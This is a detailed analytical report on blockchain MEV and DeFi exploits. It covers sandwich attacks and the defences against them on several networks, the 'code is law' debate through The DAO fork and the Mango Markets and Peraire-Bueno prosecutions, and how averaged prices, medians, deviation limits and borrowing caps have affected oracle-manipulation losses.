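A bot can sandwich an order only if it can detect the order in advance. In 2020 two researchers at Paradigm tried to rescue about $12,000 from a faulty contract, but a bot that copies any profitable transaction took the money first. Soon afterwards a group that included samczsun, who later publicised the Tornado Cash takeover, rescued over $9.6 million by sending the transaction straight to a miner, whom they had to trust not to take the money.

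Ordinary users can now do much the same through services that pass their trades directly to builders. Heimbach and colleagues found that the public queue carried 60% of swaps on Ethereum in mid-2023 and less than 20% three years later. Sandwiches in the public queue fell sharply over the same period. The researchers found 30,607 sandwiches on private trades in three years, about one for every 58 in the public queue. The bots behind them, apparently all run by one operator, kept only about $255,000 after fees. The true number of private sandwiches is probably higher, because the researchers left out bots that mostly attacked public trades. Still, private submission seems to have protected most Ethereum users who chose it.

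Some of these services run order-flow auctions, in which searchers see details of a trade and bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The services return part of the proceeds to the user and refuse bids that would harm the user. But 63% of the victims in the private sandwiches appeared in the records of at least one such auction. This doesn't prove that the auctions leaked the trades, but it shows how a service meant to share MEV with users also exposes their orders to more people.

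Private trades can also become public by accident. Sometimes the network discards a block that a validator has already broadcast, usually because the block came too late. Anyone can then read the private trades in it before they run in a later block. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 private trades that bots sandwiched after they were exposed this way.

Solana has never had an official public queue. Transactions go only to the next few validators in line, but the company Jito ran an optional service that let searchers see some of them in advance. In March 2024 Jito closed the service, citing harm to users. Organisations that direct investors' stake to validators later withdrew support from those they suspected of helping sandwich bots. The last column of the table shows the share of sandwich attacks that occurred in blocks from validators with far more of these attacks than their share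 of blocks would predict.

| Period begins | What changed | Sandwiches per day | In blocks by over-represented validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jito's service is open | 9,000 | 50% |
| March 2024 | Jito closes the service | 28,000 | 7% |
| June 2024 | Solana Foundation removes validators | 46,000 | 16% |
| February 2025 | Marinade, a staking service, blocks validators | 26,000 | 9% |
| October 2025 | Jito's staking pool removes more | 20,000 | 2% |

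The first figure is low only because there were hardly any sandwiches before late 2023. Just before the service closed, bots were making over 125,000 a day. The measures evidently stopped the suspect validators from taking part in sandwiching, and the daily number has fallen since 2024, but sandwiches are far from gone. In the latest period, 96% were spread over more than one block, compared with 13% just after the service closed.

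The victims now cluster among users of a few trading apps. Heimbach and colleagues can't say whether the apps leak orders or attract people who trade illiquid tokens. A trade can carry a flag that forbids front-running, but at the most affected app, 98.5% of the trades sandwiched since the flag's introduction carried it. The flag is binding on only one route to the validator, and most of the sandwiches seem to have used other routes. A user who sees the protection switched on could easily mistake it for a general guarantee.

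### Taking away the advantage of going first

Another approach is to restrict the order itself. Tron keeps a public queue but asks block producers to run transactions in order of arrival, so nobody can pay to go first, though bots can still get ahead by being faster. Tron says the rule blocks about 98% of front-running and that the remaining bots mostly fail. Heimbach and colleagues found 38,567 sandwich attacks there, with individual bots succeeding in 74% to 96% of attempts. The count is weak evidence of how much front-running the rule prevents, but the success rates contradict Tron's claim about the remaining bots.

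Layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, usually have one company put transactions in order and keep the queue private. This works well against sandwiches, but users must trust the company. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* found no sandwiches of economic significance on the main layer-2 networks. Heimbach and colleagues found none on Arbitrum and 1,889 on Base, which grossed about $3,000 in total. Because bots can't see the queue, they submit speculative arbitrage attempts all day. Mancino and Sevim report that these attempts used over half the computing capacity on Base and Optimism in early 2025 but accounted for less than a quarter of the fees.

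In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a while and then executes them all at the same price, so their sequence within a batch doesn't matter. If two people each spend $100 in the example pool, they each receive 83.3 tokens, whoever came first. A bot that bought and sold in the same batch would gain nothing, because both trades would execute at the same price. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed frequent batch auctions for stock exchanges to end a similar race for speed. Early proposals for batch auctions on blockchains saw little use before 2020. Batch auctions make traders wait, and somebody still has to decide which orders belong in which batch.

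If transactions were encrypted, the network would set their order before anyone could read them. Heimbach and colleagues think this would prevent many of the sandwiches they found. Encryption wouldn't help if an app leaked a trade before encrypting it, or if the trade was predictable. On Base, three accounts made nearly the same trade every two minutes or so, over 230 times, and a bot sandwiched them, apparently without seeing any of the trades in advance. Encryption would also delay the useful arbitrage that corrects prices after a trade. Ethereum's developers were still discussing competing designs in April 2026, according to The MEV Letter.

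Developers have made more progress on building the separation of builders and validators into Ethereum itself. Everstake, a company that runs validators, explains that the change would replace trusted relays with bids, commitments and payments that the protocol handles. *Checkpoint #6* (Nixo, 2025) reports that by October 2025 developers had chosen it as a main feature of an upgrade called Glamsterdam. It has not yet reached the main network. *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) lists 6 October 2026 as the activation date for a first test network. *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a second will follow on 15 December, with no date for the main network.

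The upgrade should make failures like the one in April 2023 less likely, because validators would no longer depend on an outside relay's code. It does not forbid sandwich attacks, and builders would still choose the order of transactions. It may also create new ways for the network to discard blocks, according to an analysis listed in The MEV Letter, and discarded blocks already expose private trades.

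### Auction it or suppress it?

The argument for auctioning MEV starts with the need for somebody to choose the order of transactions. Any rule for choosing rewards something, whether money, speed or volume, and people will compete on it. Bots on Tron compete on speed, while those on layer-2 networks send large numbers of speculative transactions. If the profit is going to exist anyway, an open auction keeps it from going only to the largest validators and avoids public bidding wars.

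Qin and colleagues argue that auctions make matters worse because relays exist to maximise extraction. Large prizes also threaten the blockchain, since a miner might earn more by rewriting recent blocks to capture an old opportunity than by adding new ones. They calculated that a rational miner with 10% of the computing power would rewrite blocks for a prize worth more than four times the normal block reward. The largest single opportunity they found was worth over 600 times the reward. Their threshold applied to miners, and Ethereum's present system has different costs and penalties, so it no longer holds. Their objection to treating extraction as harmless income for validators does not depend on the threshold, because users pay that income when it comes from sandwiches.

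Each side is right about a different kind of MEV. Arbitrage and liquidation will exist as long as prices differ and lenders pay outsiders to close bad loans, and auctioning these opportunities does little harm. Sandwiches depend on seeing a particular person's order before it runs. Few have been counted among Ethereum's private trades or on layer-2 networks, which suggests that sandwiches are largely avoidable. Order-flow auctions already try to sell the right to trade after a user while refusing sandwiches.

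Separating the two automatically is difficult because a ban needs a definition of a sandwich, and bots can change how they trade to fall outside it. On Solana, some already split one side of a sandwich into several trades, or use separate accounts for the purchase and the sale. Hiding orders avoids this problem because nobody has to judge motives, but it gives more power to whoever can still see the orders. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that the available defences "protect different parties". MEV-Boost was designed mainly for validators and private submission mainly for traders, and both leave a handful of builders deciding which transactions go first.

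## Did following the code settle what was allowed?

Four days after taking over $100 million from Mango Markets, Avraham Eisenberg announced on Twitter that he had run a "highly profitable trading strategy" and that his actions were legal. The law firm WilmerHale describes the episode in a note to clients, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*. Nobody seriously disputed that Mango's contracts had run as written, but people have disagreed for ten years about whether that is enough to make an exploit legitimate. Blockchain communities have had to decide by changing their own networks or voting on settlements, and since 2023 American courts have had to decide using laws much older than smart contracts.

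### The case for "code is law"

Many people in cryptocurrency hold that any activity on a blockchain is permissible as long as it follows the logic of the code. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains the slogan "code is law" this way. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, popularized the phrase in 1999, before blockchains existed, but he meant that software constrains people as effectively as legislation and deserves as much public scrutiny.

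Coin Center, an advocacy group for open cryptocurrency networks, made one of the strongest statements of this position in a 2025 brief to a New York court. The brief supported Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers whom prosecutors had charged over the April 2023 relay failure, in which sandwich bots lost about $25 million.

Coin Center argues that "honest" has a technical meaning in these networks. An honest validator obeys the rules that software can check, such as the rule that nobody may spend the same coin twice. Software can detect a breach with arithmetic, without examining anyone's motives. The designers expected dishonesty in the everyday sense and tried to make it unprofitable or harmless, so that strangers could deal with each other without government backing. Everyone who joins knows this and pursues profit as far as the rules allow. The owners of the bots did the same when they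 bet large sums on their software's ability to exploit ordinary users.

Ethereum also imposes its own penalties. A validator has to deposit 32 ether and is "slashed", losing some of that deposit, if it signs two conflicting blocks. The network automatically slashed the brothers' validator. In Coin Center's view, that was the only penalty the community had agreed on, and a felony conviction would replace a carefully set penalty with one chosen by a few prosecutors.

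Coin Center's most persuasive argument is that validators need fair notice of the rules. Prospective validators can read the code, but not a norm that a prosecutor first states years later. Ethereum had switched from miners to validators only seven months before the incident, and people were still arguing about how validators should behave. Depositors also want certainty. They lend through a contract partly because nobody can add conditions afterwards, and if a court adds one, even for a good reason, it might later add others that are unjustified.

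Other parts of Coin Center's argument are weaker. The whole deposit of 32 ether was worth about $58,000 at the time, and the penalty exists to keep validators in agreement about which block comes next, so the designers can hardly have meant it as the punishment for taking $25 million. Coin Center also considers only Ethereum's own rules, while the check that failed was in a relay, a separate program outside those rules.

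The DAO's exploiter broke none of Ethereum's rules. The fault was in The DAO's own contract, and the network intervened anyway. Yet the brief cites The DAO as an example of the debate that breaks out when someone does break Ethereum's rules.

### The DAO and the fork

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people put in ether worth about $150 million, around 14% of all the ether in existence, and planned to vote on how to invest it. Members who disliked a decision could leave with their share. The contract paid departing members before updating its records, and on 17 June someone exploited this to collect the same share repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

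The next day, someone claiming to be the exploiter published an anonymous open letter saying they had taken the ether rightfully. Nobody has confirmed who wrote it, and its cryptographic signature was invalid. The argument was still serious, because under The DAO's published terms the code was the agreement, and no explanation in ordinary language could modify it.

This makes the exploit hard to classify. The fund's white paper described a proportional payout to departing members, and the code paid out more than that, which would normally make it a bug, class (b). Under the terms, however, the code prevailed over any such description, so the exploiter could cite a written statement that the code was the entire agreement. Neither Eisenberg nor the Peraire-Buenos could cite anything as favorable.

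Ethereum's community reversed the exploit anyway. A rule of The DAO kept the exploiter from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, which left time for a debate. Developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This was a hard fork, a change that makes computers running the new version incompatible with those running the old one, so each operator had to choose between them. In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 87% of the votes favoured the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. Most operators switched on 20 July.

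A minority rejected the fork and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the exploiter still had the ether. They argued that a network that reverses one unpopular transaction will come under pressure to reverse others, and that investors who hadn't checked the contract should bear the loss. The fork left the transaction history in place and moved only the disputed ether, so Coin Center's description of it as a rollback is slightly misleading. Cronos validators did roll back their chain after the Tectonic exploit, erasing nearly two hours of everyone's transactions.

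Forks did not become a routine remedy. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a contract that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Nobody else held the ether, so releasing it would have taken nothing from anyone. Ether holders still voted narrowly against a proposal to release it, and developers never adopted the proposal. It is hard to find a principle that supports the DAO fork but not this one. The most likely explanation is that a much larger share of the people who had to agree had money in The DAO than in the frozen wallets.

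Someone who believes that code is law can reply that the fork also followed the rules, since anyone may run whatever software they like. That seems right, but it means that following the code settles what is allowed only until enough people decide to change it.

In December 2025 Gnosis Chain, a smaller network than Ethereum, forked to recover money taken in an exploit, as Ethereum had in 2016. The month before, someone had used an arithmetic fault in Balancer, an exchange that runs on several blockchains, to take more than $100 million in all. Validators on Gnosis Chain first froze the part of the money that was there, and the network then forked to recover about $9 million, DL News reports. No lasting rival network seems to have come out of the fork. Balancer had lost far more to the same fault on Ethereum, which did not fork this time.

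### Mango's settlement and the first trial

Mango's token holders instead voted in October 2022 to let Eisenberg keep about $47 million as a bounty if he returned the rest, and promised not to pursue a criminal investigation. He returned about $67 million, which helped Mango repay its customers. The company behind Mango later sued him for the remainder, arguing that the holders had agreed under duress. The argument has some merit, because customers couldn't get their deposits back without his cooperation.

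The vote did not bind the US government. The Department of Justice's January 2023 indictment, *United States of America v. Avraham Eisenberg*, describes a scheme to obtain about $110 million by fraud. In 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud carried out through electronic communications).

On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, for two unrelated reasons.

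The judge vacated the two commodities convictions over venue. US prosecutors must bring a case in a district where the offence took place, and they had chosen New York. Eisenberg was in Puerto Rico at the time, and nobody alleged that Mango or the three exchanges where he bought its token were based in New York. The prosecutors pointed to a Mango user there and to a New York company that supplied technology to one of the exchanges, but the judge thought this was too little. He did find that Eisenberg had manipulated the token's price, which WilmerHale says could potentially be charged in another district. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute those counts again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

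Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person who receives it. The prosecutors argued that by using Mango's "borrow" function, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay. Judge Subramanian replied that nothing at the trial showed that Mango required anyone to repay, keep enough collateral or refrain from manipulating prices. Mango had no terms of service, only the word "borrow", which he said could just as well have been "access collateral". The platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg hadn't stated anything untrue about it. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud.

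Subramanian wrote that the platform measured the collateral's "actual value". That is hard to accept as economics, since Eisenberg had just inflated the price, but the legal point still holds. A loan applicant who invents an income on a form has made a false statement. Eisenberg made no statement about the price, but traded until the lender's own measurement was wrong. The laws against market manipulation cover that kind of conduct, and the judge found that Eisenberg had engaged in it.

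The ruling therefore gives only limited support to "code is law". WilmerHale points out that Mango's code was relevant to what its users could expect of one another. The code did not excuse purchases on three other exchanges, and the judge assessed those purchases by their effect on the wider market.

The government appealed, and in a brief of 22 December 2025 it accused the judge of ignoring evidence. Prosecutors wrote that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. Mango's user guide also explained that borrowers pay interest and must keep their "Health Ratio" above zero until they have repaid. Prosecutors added that fraud doesn't require a written contract, and that Mango's algorithm wasn't special, since banks also use programs to approve loans. People controlled Mango's program and could pause it, as they did once they noticed the exploit.

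The user guide is the strongest of these points because it stated the purpose of lending where any user could read it. But Eisenberg's account met the required health ratio when he borrowed. The duty to maintain that ratio until he repaid counts against him, if a product guide can impose a duty at all. The comparison with banks is less convincing, because a bank makes applicants answer questions and sign their answers, while Eisenberg could borrow from Mango without answering any. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, does not seem to have ruled as of early December 2026.

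### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

The Peraire-Bueno case looked more like deception than Eisenberg's did. Prosecutors said the brothers placed bait transactions to attract particular sandwich bots, then used their validator to send a relay a signed block header with false entries, which induced the relay to reveal the bots' trades. At the trial, prosecutors showed one bot exchanging $2.3 million in USDC for $8.25 worth of a minor token. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed such trades if they had known what would follow.

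Both sides presented the trial as a test of whether code is law, according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*. The defence compared the brothers to a baseball player stealing a base, which the rules allow and the other team is supposed to prevent. Much of the argument was about intent. Prosecutors wanted the judge, Jessica Clarke, to tell jurors they could convict even if the brothers hadn't known their actions were illegal, which the defence called outrageous. DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared* reports that Clarke told the jurors that "wrongful" meant having a bad purpose, and that the brothers did not need to know they were breaking the law.

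That left the jury to decide whether a purpose was bad in a market where every participant was trying to take money from the others. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) describes a highly technical three-week trial followed by three days of deliberation. In their eleventh note to the judge, the jurors wrote that some of them had cried and many had not slept. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because they could not agree.

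A year later, on 16 November 2026, she acquitted the brothers herself. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), she reasoned that the false entries were not material because the relay never checked them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, and noted that these took place outside any regulated market with rules against such conduct. She accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost but held that this did not make it fraud.

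Oddly, this reasoning means that the less a program checks, the harder it is to defraud. If the relay had examined those entries and accepted plausible false values, the same charge might have succeeded. Fraud consists of misleading somebody, and a program can't be misled about a fact it never examines. Specification gaming usually exploits what a program doesn't check, so fraud is an awkward charge for it.

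Neither judge made a special exception for blockchains. WilmerHale compares Subramanian's ruling with two recent Second Circuit decisions. In the first case, a bank bought pounds before carrying out a client's order for about 2.25 billion of them and earned about $7 million when the price rose, much as a sandwich bot does. The court voided the conviction of Mark Johnson, who ran the trading, because the Supreme Court had since limited wire fraud to the loss of traditional kinds of property. In the second, the manager of an online marketplace secretly bought digital collectibles that he knew its homepage was about to feature. The court held that departing from "fundamental honesty and fair play" wasn't enough for a conviction. WilmerHale expects courts to keep supporting prosecutions of people who create artificial prices or break established market rules.

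### What can still change

*Code is Law*, Toon's (2026) report on the brothers' acquittal, has a headline that Clarke's opinion does not support. Clarke considered only whether the trial evidence, read as favorably to the government as possible, could support the charges. She wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Subramanian's decision is equally narrow, and neither judge declared such exploits lawful.

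| Defendant | Charge | Result so far | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg | Commodities fraud and manipulation | Judge vacated the convictions: wrong venue | Charges in another district |
| Eisenberg | Wire fraud | Judge acquitted: no false statement shown | Appeal could restore the jury's verdict |
| Peraire-Buenos | Wire fraud and conspiracy | Judge acquitted: no material misrepresentation | No retrial |
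| Peraire-Buenos | Conspiracy to launder money | Judge acquitted: no proceeds of fraud | No retrial |
| Medjedovic | Wire fraud, computer damage, attempted extortion, money laundering | Pending | Trial |

Prosecutors can appeal the wire-fraud acquittal in the Mango case but not the one in the Peraire-Bueno case. US law generally lets them appeal when a judge sets aside a guilty verdict, because a successful appeal merely reinstates it. An acquittal after a hung jury is final because there is no verdict to reinstate. If the Second Circuit sides with the government over Mango, it could reject much of the reasoning that helped the Peraire-Buenos, but they would still be free.

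The prosecution of Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian, may provide a broader test. In an indictment unsealed in February 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn accuse him of taking about $65 million by exploiting Indexed Finance in 2021 and an exchange called KyberSwap in November 2023. Medjedovic has defended the Indexed Finance exploit on "code is law" grounds. In a civil case over that exploit, an Ontario judge ordered him to hand the tokens to a neutral custodian, and issued an arrest warrant when he didn't appear.

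The fraud charge against Medjedovic could run into the same difficulty over false statements, but some of the other charges don't depend on one. Prosecutors say he damaged a protected computer and tried to extort KyberSwap by offering to return half the money in exchange for control of the protocol. A jury could reject the claim that his trades deceived anyone and still convict him of attempted extortion. Exploiters who bargain over the return of money have usually treated it as a negotiation, as Eisenberg did with Mango's token holders. An extortion conviction would make such bargaining riskier, which might discourage some exploits but could also make the money harder to recover.

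### Had anyone written the purpose down?

At a hearing in early 2026 on whether to dismiss the charges against the Peraire-Buenos, the two sides argued mainly over whether a proposed transaction, such as the bait, amounted to a promise. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that Patrick Looby, James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, denied that the bait transactions promised anything about the order of trades in the block. The two sides also disagreed over what anyone had put in writing. Looby compared the case to Eisenberg's, saying that Mango had no terms forbidding what Eisenberg did and that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had any terms of service.

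Clarke asked whether the slashing penalty operated like a rule. Looby answered that it was merely a "disincentive". His answer is slightly at odds with Coin Center's brief, which treats slashing as the community's complete and sufficient sanction. If the lost ether was a punishment, Ethereum did forbid what the validator did, but if it was a price, the validator was free to do it and pay. The code doesn't determine which it was, because the validator loses the same amount either way.

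The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, said it didn't matter whether there were terms of service, because the brothers had set out to deceive at nearly every step. She also cited MEV-Boost's specifications, which described software that was supposed to prevent validators from modifying blocks. Its maker, Flashbots, had fixed the fault within 24 hours. Kudla argued that this made the case very different from Eisenberg's.

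Kudla relied on the same evidence that puts the relay failure in class (b), and Clarke's acquittal doesn't contradict that classification. A specification describes what a program should do, so it can show that the program failed without imposing any duty on its users. The designers' purpose was on record, but validators had never promised to respect it. Mango's user guide comes closer to imposing a duty because it describes what borrowers must do, which is presumably why the government relied on it so heavily.

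The obvious lesson for protocols is to publish terms of use. If Mango had required users to accept terms that forbade price manipulation and obliged borrowers to repay, Subramanian could not have written that there was just the word "borrow". Terms would cost almost nothing compared with the losses, and users could read them in advance, which would address Coin Center's complaint about fair notice.

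Written terms would not help everywhere. Anyone can send a transaction straight to a contract without visiting the website that displays the terms, and some protocols have no company to make an agreement with. An exploiter whom nobody can identify has little to fear from breaking the terms. Terms can also favor the exploiter, as The DAO's did by giving the code priority over the project's own explanation of it.

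It is also hard to decide what to forbid. A ban on manipulating prices would have covered the Mango exploit, but not the exploits of a missing check at Euler or borrowed votes at Beanstalk. A ban on defeating the purpose of the protocol would cover all three, but honest traders would have to guess how a court might later define that purpose. Even with the ban on price manipulation, someone would have to decide when a large purchase counts as manipulation.

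## Which changes to the rules worked?

Protocols have mostly relied on changing their code because written terms have limits. Averages, medians and deviation limits make a false price more expensive to create, while borrowing caps and isolated markets reduce what an attacker can gain from one. DAOs can keep borrowed votes from counting or delay the result long enough for people to object.

### Averaged prices

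A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, replaces a pool's latest quote with its average over a period such as the last 30 minutes. Suppose a token normally trades at $1 and somebody pushes the quote to $4 for one 12-second block. The average over 1,800 seconds is then

(1,788 × $1 + 12 × $4) / 1,800 ≈ $1.02.

At the false price, a lender with the 75% limit would lend $6,000 against 2,000 tokens. Using the average, it would lend about $1,530, only $30 more than it should. A flash loan usually can't gain even that $30, because the borrower has to undo the purchase to repay the loan, and an average that records only the price at the end of each block excludes the false price. Xiong and colleagues report that Warp Finance, a lender that lost about $7.8 million to a flash-loan exploit in December 2020, used a pool's current price with no averaging.

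The example assumes that other traders restore the price by the next block, that the average covers 30 minutes, and that the false price is not too extreme. A single block at $451 would also bring the average to $4. In the example pool, with $1,000 on each side, that would take a purchase of about $20,000 instead of the $1,000 needed without averaging, so averaging over 150 blocks makes the purchase about 20 times as large, not 150 times. In *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022) question the common belief that the cost rises in proportion to the length of the average. Their results concern the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which the exchange Uniswap adopted in its third version, would be only about $1.04 after the same block.

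Inverse Finance, a lender on Ethereum, used an averaged price and still lost $15.6 million on 2 April 2022. The exploiter bought INV, Inverse's own governance token, in a thinly traded pool. *INV Price Manipulation Incident* (Patb, 2022), the company's post-mortem, blames a bug in the length of the averaging window, which let INV's reported price reach $20,926. The exploiter started with 901 ether, used no flash loan, and borrowed 1,588 ether, along with bitcoin and dollar tokens, against the overvalued INV. A trading specialist quoted in Rekt's *Inverse Finance* observed that the exploiter had held the price at an absurd level over several blocks and kept bots from correcting it.

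So two of the assumptions failed at once. The window was a coding fault, class (b), but Inverse had also chosen to lend against its own token at the price in a small pool. A correct average would have reduced the risk of that choice without removing it. Inverse lost $1.26 million to another price manipulation that June.

Using an average price also has a drawback when nobody is cheating, because it delays liquidation. The loan described at the start, $750 against 10 tokens, can be liquidated once the token's price drops below $93.75. If the price falls steadily from $100 by a dollar a minute, a lender using the live price can start selling after about six minutes. A lender using the 30-minute average has to wait about 19 minutes, when the token is at about $81. The collateral is then worth $806, which leaves little room for the discount that attracts liquidators.

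### Medians and deviation limits

A lender can also use the median price from three or more sources, so that a manipulator has to corrupt at least two. This works only if the prices at those sources are hard to move, and they were not hard to move on the exchanges that priced Mango's token.

A deviation limit compares each new price with a reference, such as a recent average, and rejects the price or suspends lending if they differ too much. This limit would have caught the false price at Nostra. Xiong and colleagues found that Twindex, a protocol that lost about $3.8 million in 2022, had no such limit and accepted prices more than 50% outside the normal range.

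In August 2026 the same researchers published a simulation of a price feed that combines an average with a deviation limit. Their pool held 100 ether and 200,000 USDC, so ether started at $2,000. A sale of 50 ether cut the pool's price by 55.56% to $888.89, which an unprotected lender would have used. The protected feed used the average price and was set to shut down if the pool's price moved more than 10% from that average. The average stayed within 5% of the starting price, and the shutdown worked.

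The 5% figure follows almost directly from the arithmetic. A false quote that lasts one block moves an average of n blocks by 55.56%/n, which is under 5% for any average of at least 12 blocks. The simulation shows that the average and the limit work together as intended, but only on one pool and for one size of trade. It contained no traders who adapt to the defence, so it can't measure how often the defence would stop a real manipulator. It also left out genuine crashes, in which a fall of more than 10% could trigger the same limit and leave a lender without a price when it needs to liquidate loans.

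### Venus and the frozen price of Luna

A safety limit stopped a price feed in May 2022, when the cryptocurrency Luna lost almost all its value. According to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, Chainlink's feed for Luna had a built-in minimum price of $0.10. On 12 May the market price fell below that minimum, and the feed stopped at $0.107.

Venus, a lender on BNB Chain, kept accepting Luna at that price. According to Venus Protocol's own account, its team noticed the gap four hours later, when Luna was trading at about $0.01 and a few accounts were depositing large amounts of it. At that point anyone could buy $1,000 of Luna and have Venus count it as about $10,700 of collateral. The team paused the protocol about six hours after the feed stopped. Venus's first tally of the loss was about $14.2 million, higher than the figure in an early report, The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency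 leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. In a statement quoted in that report, Chainlink's team promised to improve its approach to such circuit breakers.

The floor was presumably meant to keep out absurd prices, but in this case the absurd price was correct. Suspending the feed would have been harmless if Venus had stopped lending against Luna at the same moment, but neither system was programmed to ensure this.

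Blizz Finance, a smaller lender on the Avalanche network, used the same feed and lost everything, around $8.3 million. Rekt attributes this to Blizz's timelock, which kept the team from reacting in time. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* quotes Blizz's announcement that it had no treasury and did not intend to resume. Venus held about $1 billion and lost roughly 1.4% of it. Both lenders received the same false price on the same day, so the comparison is unusually good evidence that being able to pause quickly helps. But it is only one pair, and Venus was over a hundred times larger, which would have kept its percentage loss down anyway.

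Venus promised backup feeds, automatic alerts and a way to pause one market at a time. OpenZeppelin describes a later design in which Venus checks that prices from several oracles agree within set bounds before using one. This design costs more to run, and someone has to choose the bounds.

Outdated prices seem to cause fewer losses than manipulated ones. In *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 276 real attacks and 91 faults that auditors had found. Only five of the 367 depended on a fixed or stale price. But the researchers were collecting cases of manipulation, so they would have missed many losses in which a price feed stopped.

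### Did better price feeds reduce losses?

*The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, by the bug-bounty company Immunefi, attributes the near disappearance of flash-loan attacks to averaged prices, Chainlink feeds and designs that account for manipulation within a transaction. Much of its evidence is a falling share of total losses, but the dollar losses also fell, so growth in other losses doesn't explain the decline. By Immunefi's totals, flash-loan price manipulation and re-entrancy together fell from about 19% of $2.62 billion in 2022 (around $500 million) to under 1% of $680 million in 2025 (less than $7 million).

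The difficulty is in deciding what counts. Cao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DeFiFusion*, compiled a list of price manipulations on six blockchains. Adding up those that cost at least $1 million gives these totals:

| Year | Attacks | Total loss | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | $46 million | Harvest, $21.5 million |
| 2021 | 15 | $306 million | Cream Finance, $130 million |
| 2022 | 7 | $38 million | Inverse Finance, $15.6 million |
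| 2023 | 10 | $159 million | BonqDAO, $88 million |
| 2024 | 7 | $42 million | UwU Lend, $19 million |
| 2025 | 6 | $187 million | Balancer, $128 million |
| 2026, to mid-June | 2 | $3 million | Moonwell, $1.8 million |

The number of large attacks has fallen since 2021, but the dollar totals show no steady trend because one or two incidents dominate most years. Whether 2025 looks good or bad depends on the Balancer exploit alone. Cao and colleagues call it a price manipulation, while Immunefi classifies it as a fault in the protocol's own logic. Immunefi's classification seems better, since an arithmetic fault made the exploit possible and no outside price feed would have helped.

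The amount of money at risk also grew. DeFi held about $25 billion at the start of 2021 and, according to Cao and colleagues, over $120 billion in early 2026. Attacks in 2020 took about 0.18% of the first figure, and attacks in 2025 took about 0.16% of the second, or 0.05% without Balancer. These ratios are rough, and the 2020 one is too low because DeFi held much less for most of that year. Chainalysis found something similar for DeFi thefts of all kinds. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports that losses stayed low while deposits recovered, whereas the two had risen together in earlier cycles.

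Other counts are too inconsistent to establish the trend. *From Means to Medians* (2025), a paper on price benchmark design, cites Chainalysis's count of 41 oracle manipulations in 2022, costing $403.2 million. Cao and colleagues list seven large ones that year, but they cover only six blockchains and exclude Solana, where Mango lost its money. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, counts 43 oracle and price incidents costing $666 million between January 2022 and March 2026. If Beyer and Chainalysis used the same definition, only two such attacks would have occurred after 2022, yet Cao and colleagues list 25 large ones in that period.

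Wu and colleagues offer the most useful explanation of these differences. Averaging addresses the fault of reading a live market price directly, but only 27.2% of the attacks they examined exploited that fault. In 26.1%, a token's own code changed a pool's holdings outside normal trading, which then moved the price. In others, the protocol miscounted its own assets. An accurate price feed for the underlying asset would not have prevented the attack on the lender Onyx, for example, because the attacker inflated the recorded value of deposit receipts by transferring assets directly into the contract, then borrowed against the receipts.

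The evidence supports a narrower claim than Immunefi's. Exploits that distort a live price within one transaction have become rarer, and the timing of the decline fits the spread of averaged prices and outside price feeds. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *The Threat Landscape*, which uses a separate set of incidents, also places the peak of flash-loan attacks in 2020 and 2021. Hall and Stieger's finding that flash-loan losses have shifted towards faulty logic is also consistent with this claim. But Immunefi also credits audits, bug bounties and better standard components, which spread over the same years, and nobody seems to have compared similar lenders with and without an averaged price. Cao and colleagues' list ends before the exploits of Moonwell, Tectonic and Nostra in August and September 2026. In at least the Tectonic case, the exploiter held the price up for 20 minutes, which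 a short average does little to protect against.

### Limits on damage

A borrowing cap limits the total that people can borrow against one kind of collateral. Suppose a lender holds $120 million and caps borrowing against a minor token at $1 million. It can lose only about $1 million through that token, whether the price is false, the issuer has collapsed or the token's code has an unforeseen fault. Tectonic's exploiter borrowed $120.4 million against a token with about $1.34 million of liquidity. A cap equal to that liquidity would have prevented about 99% of the borrowing.

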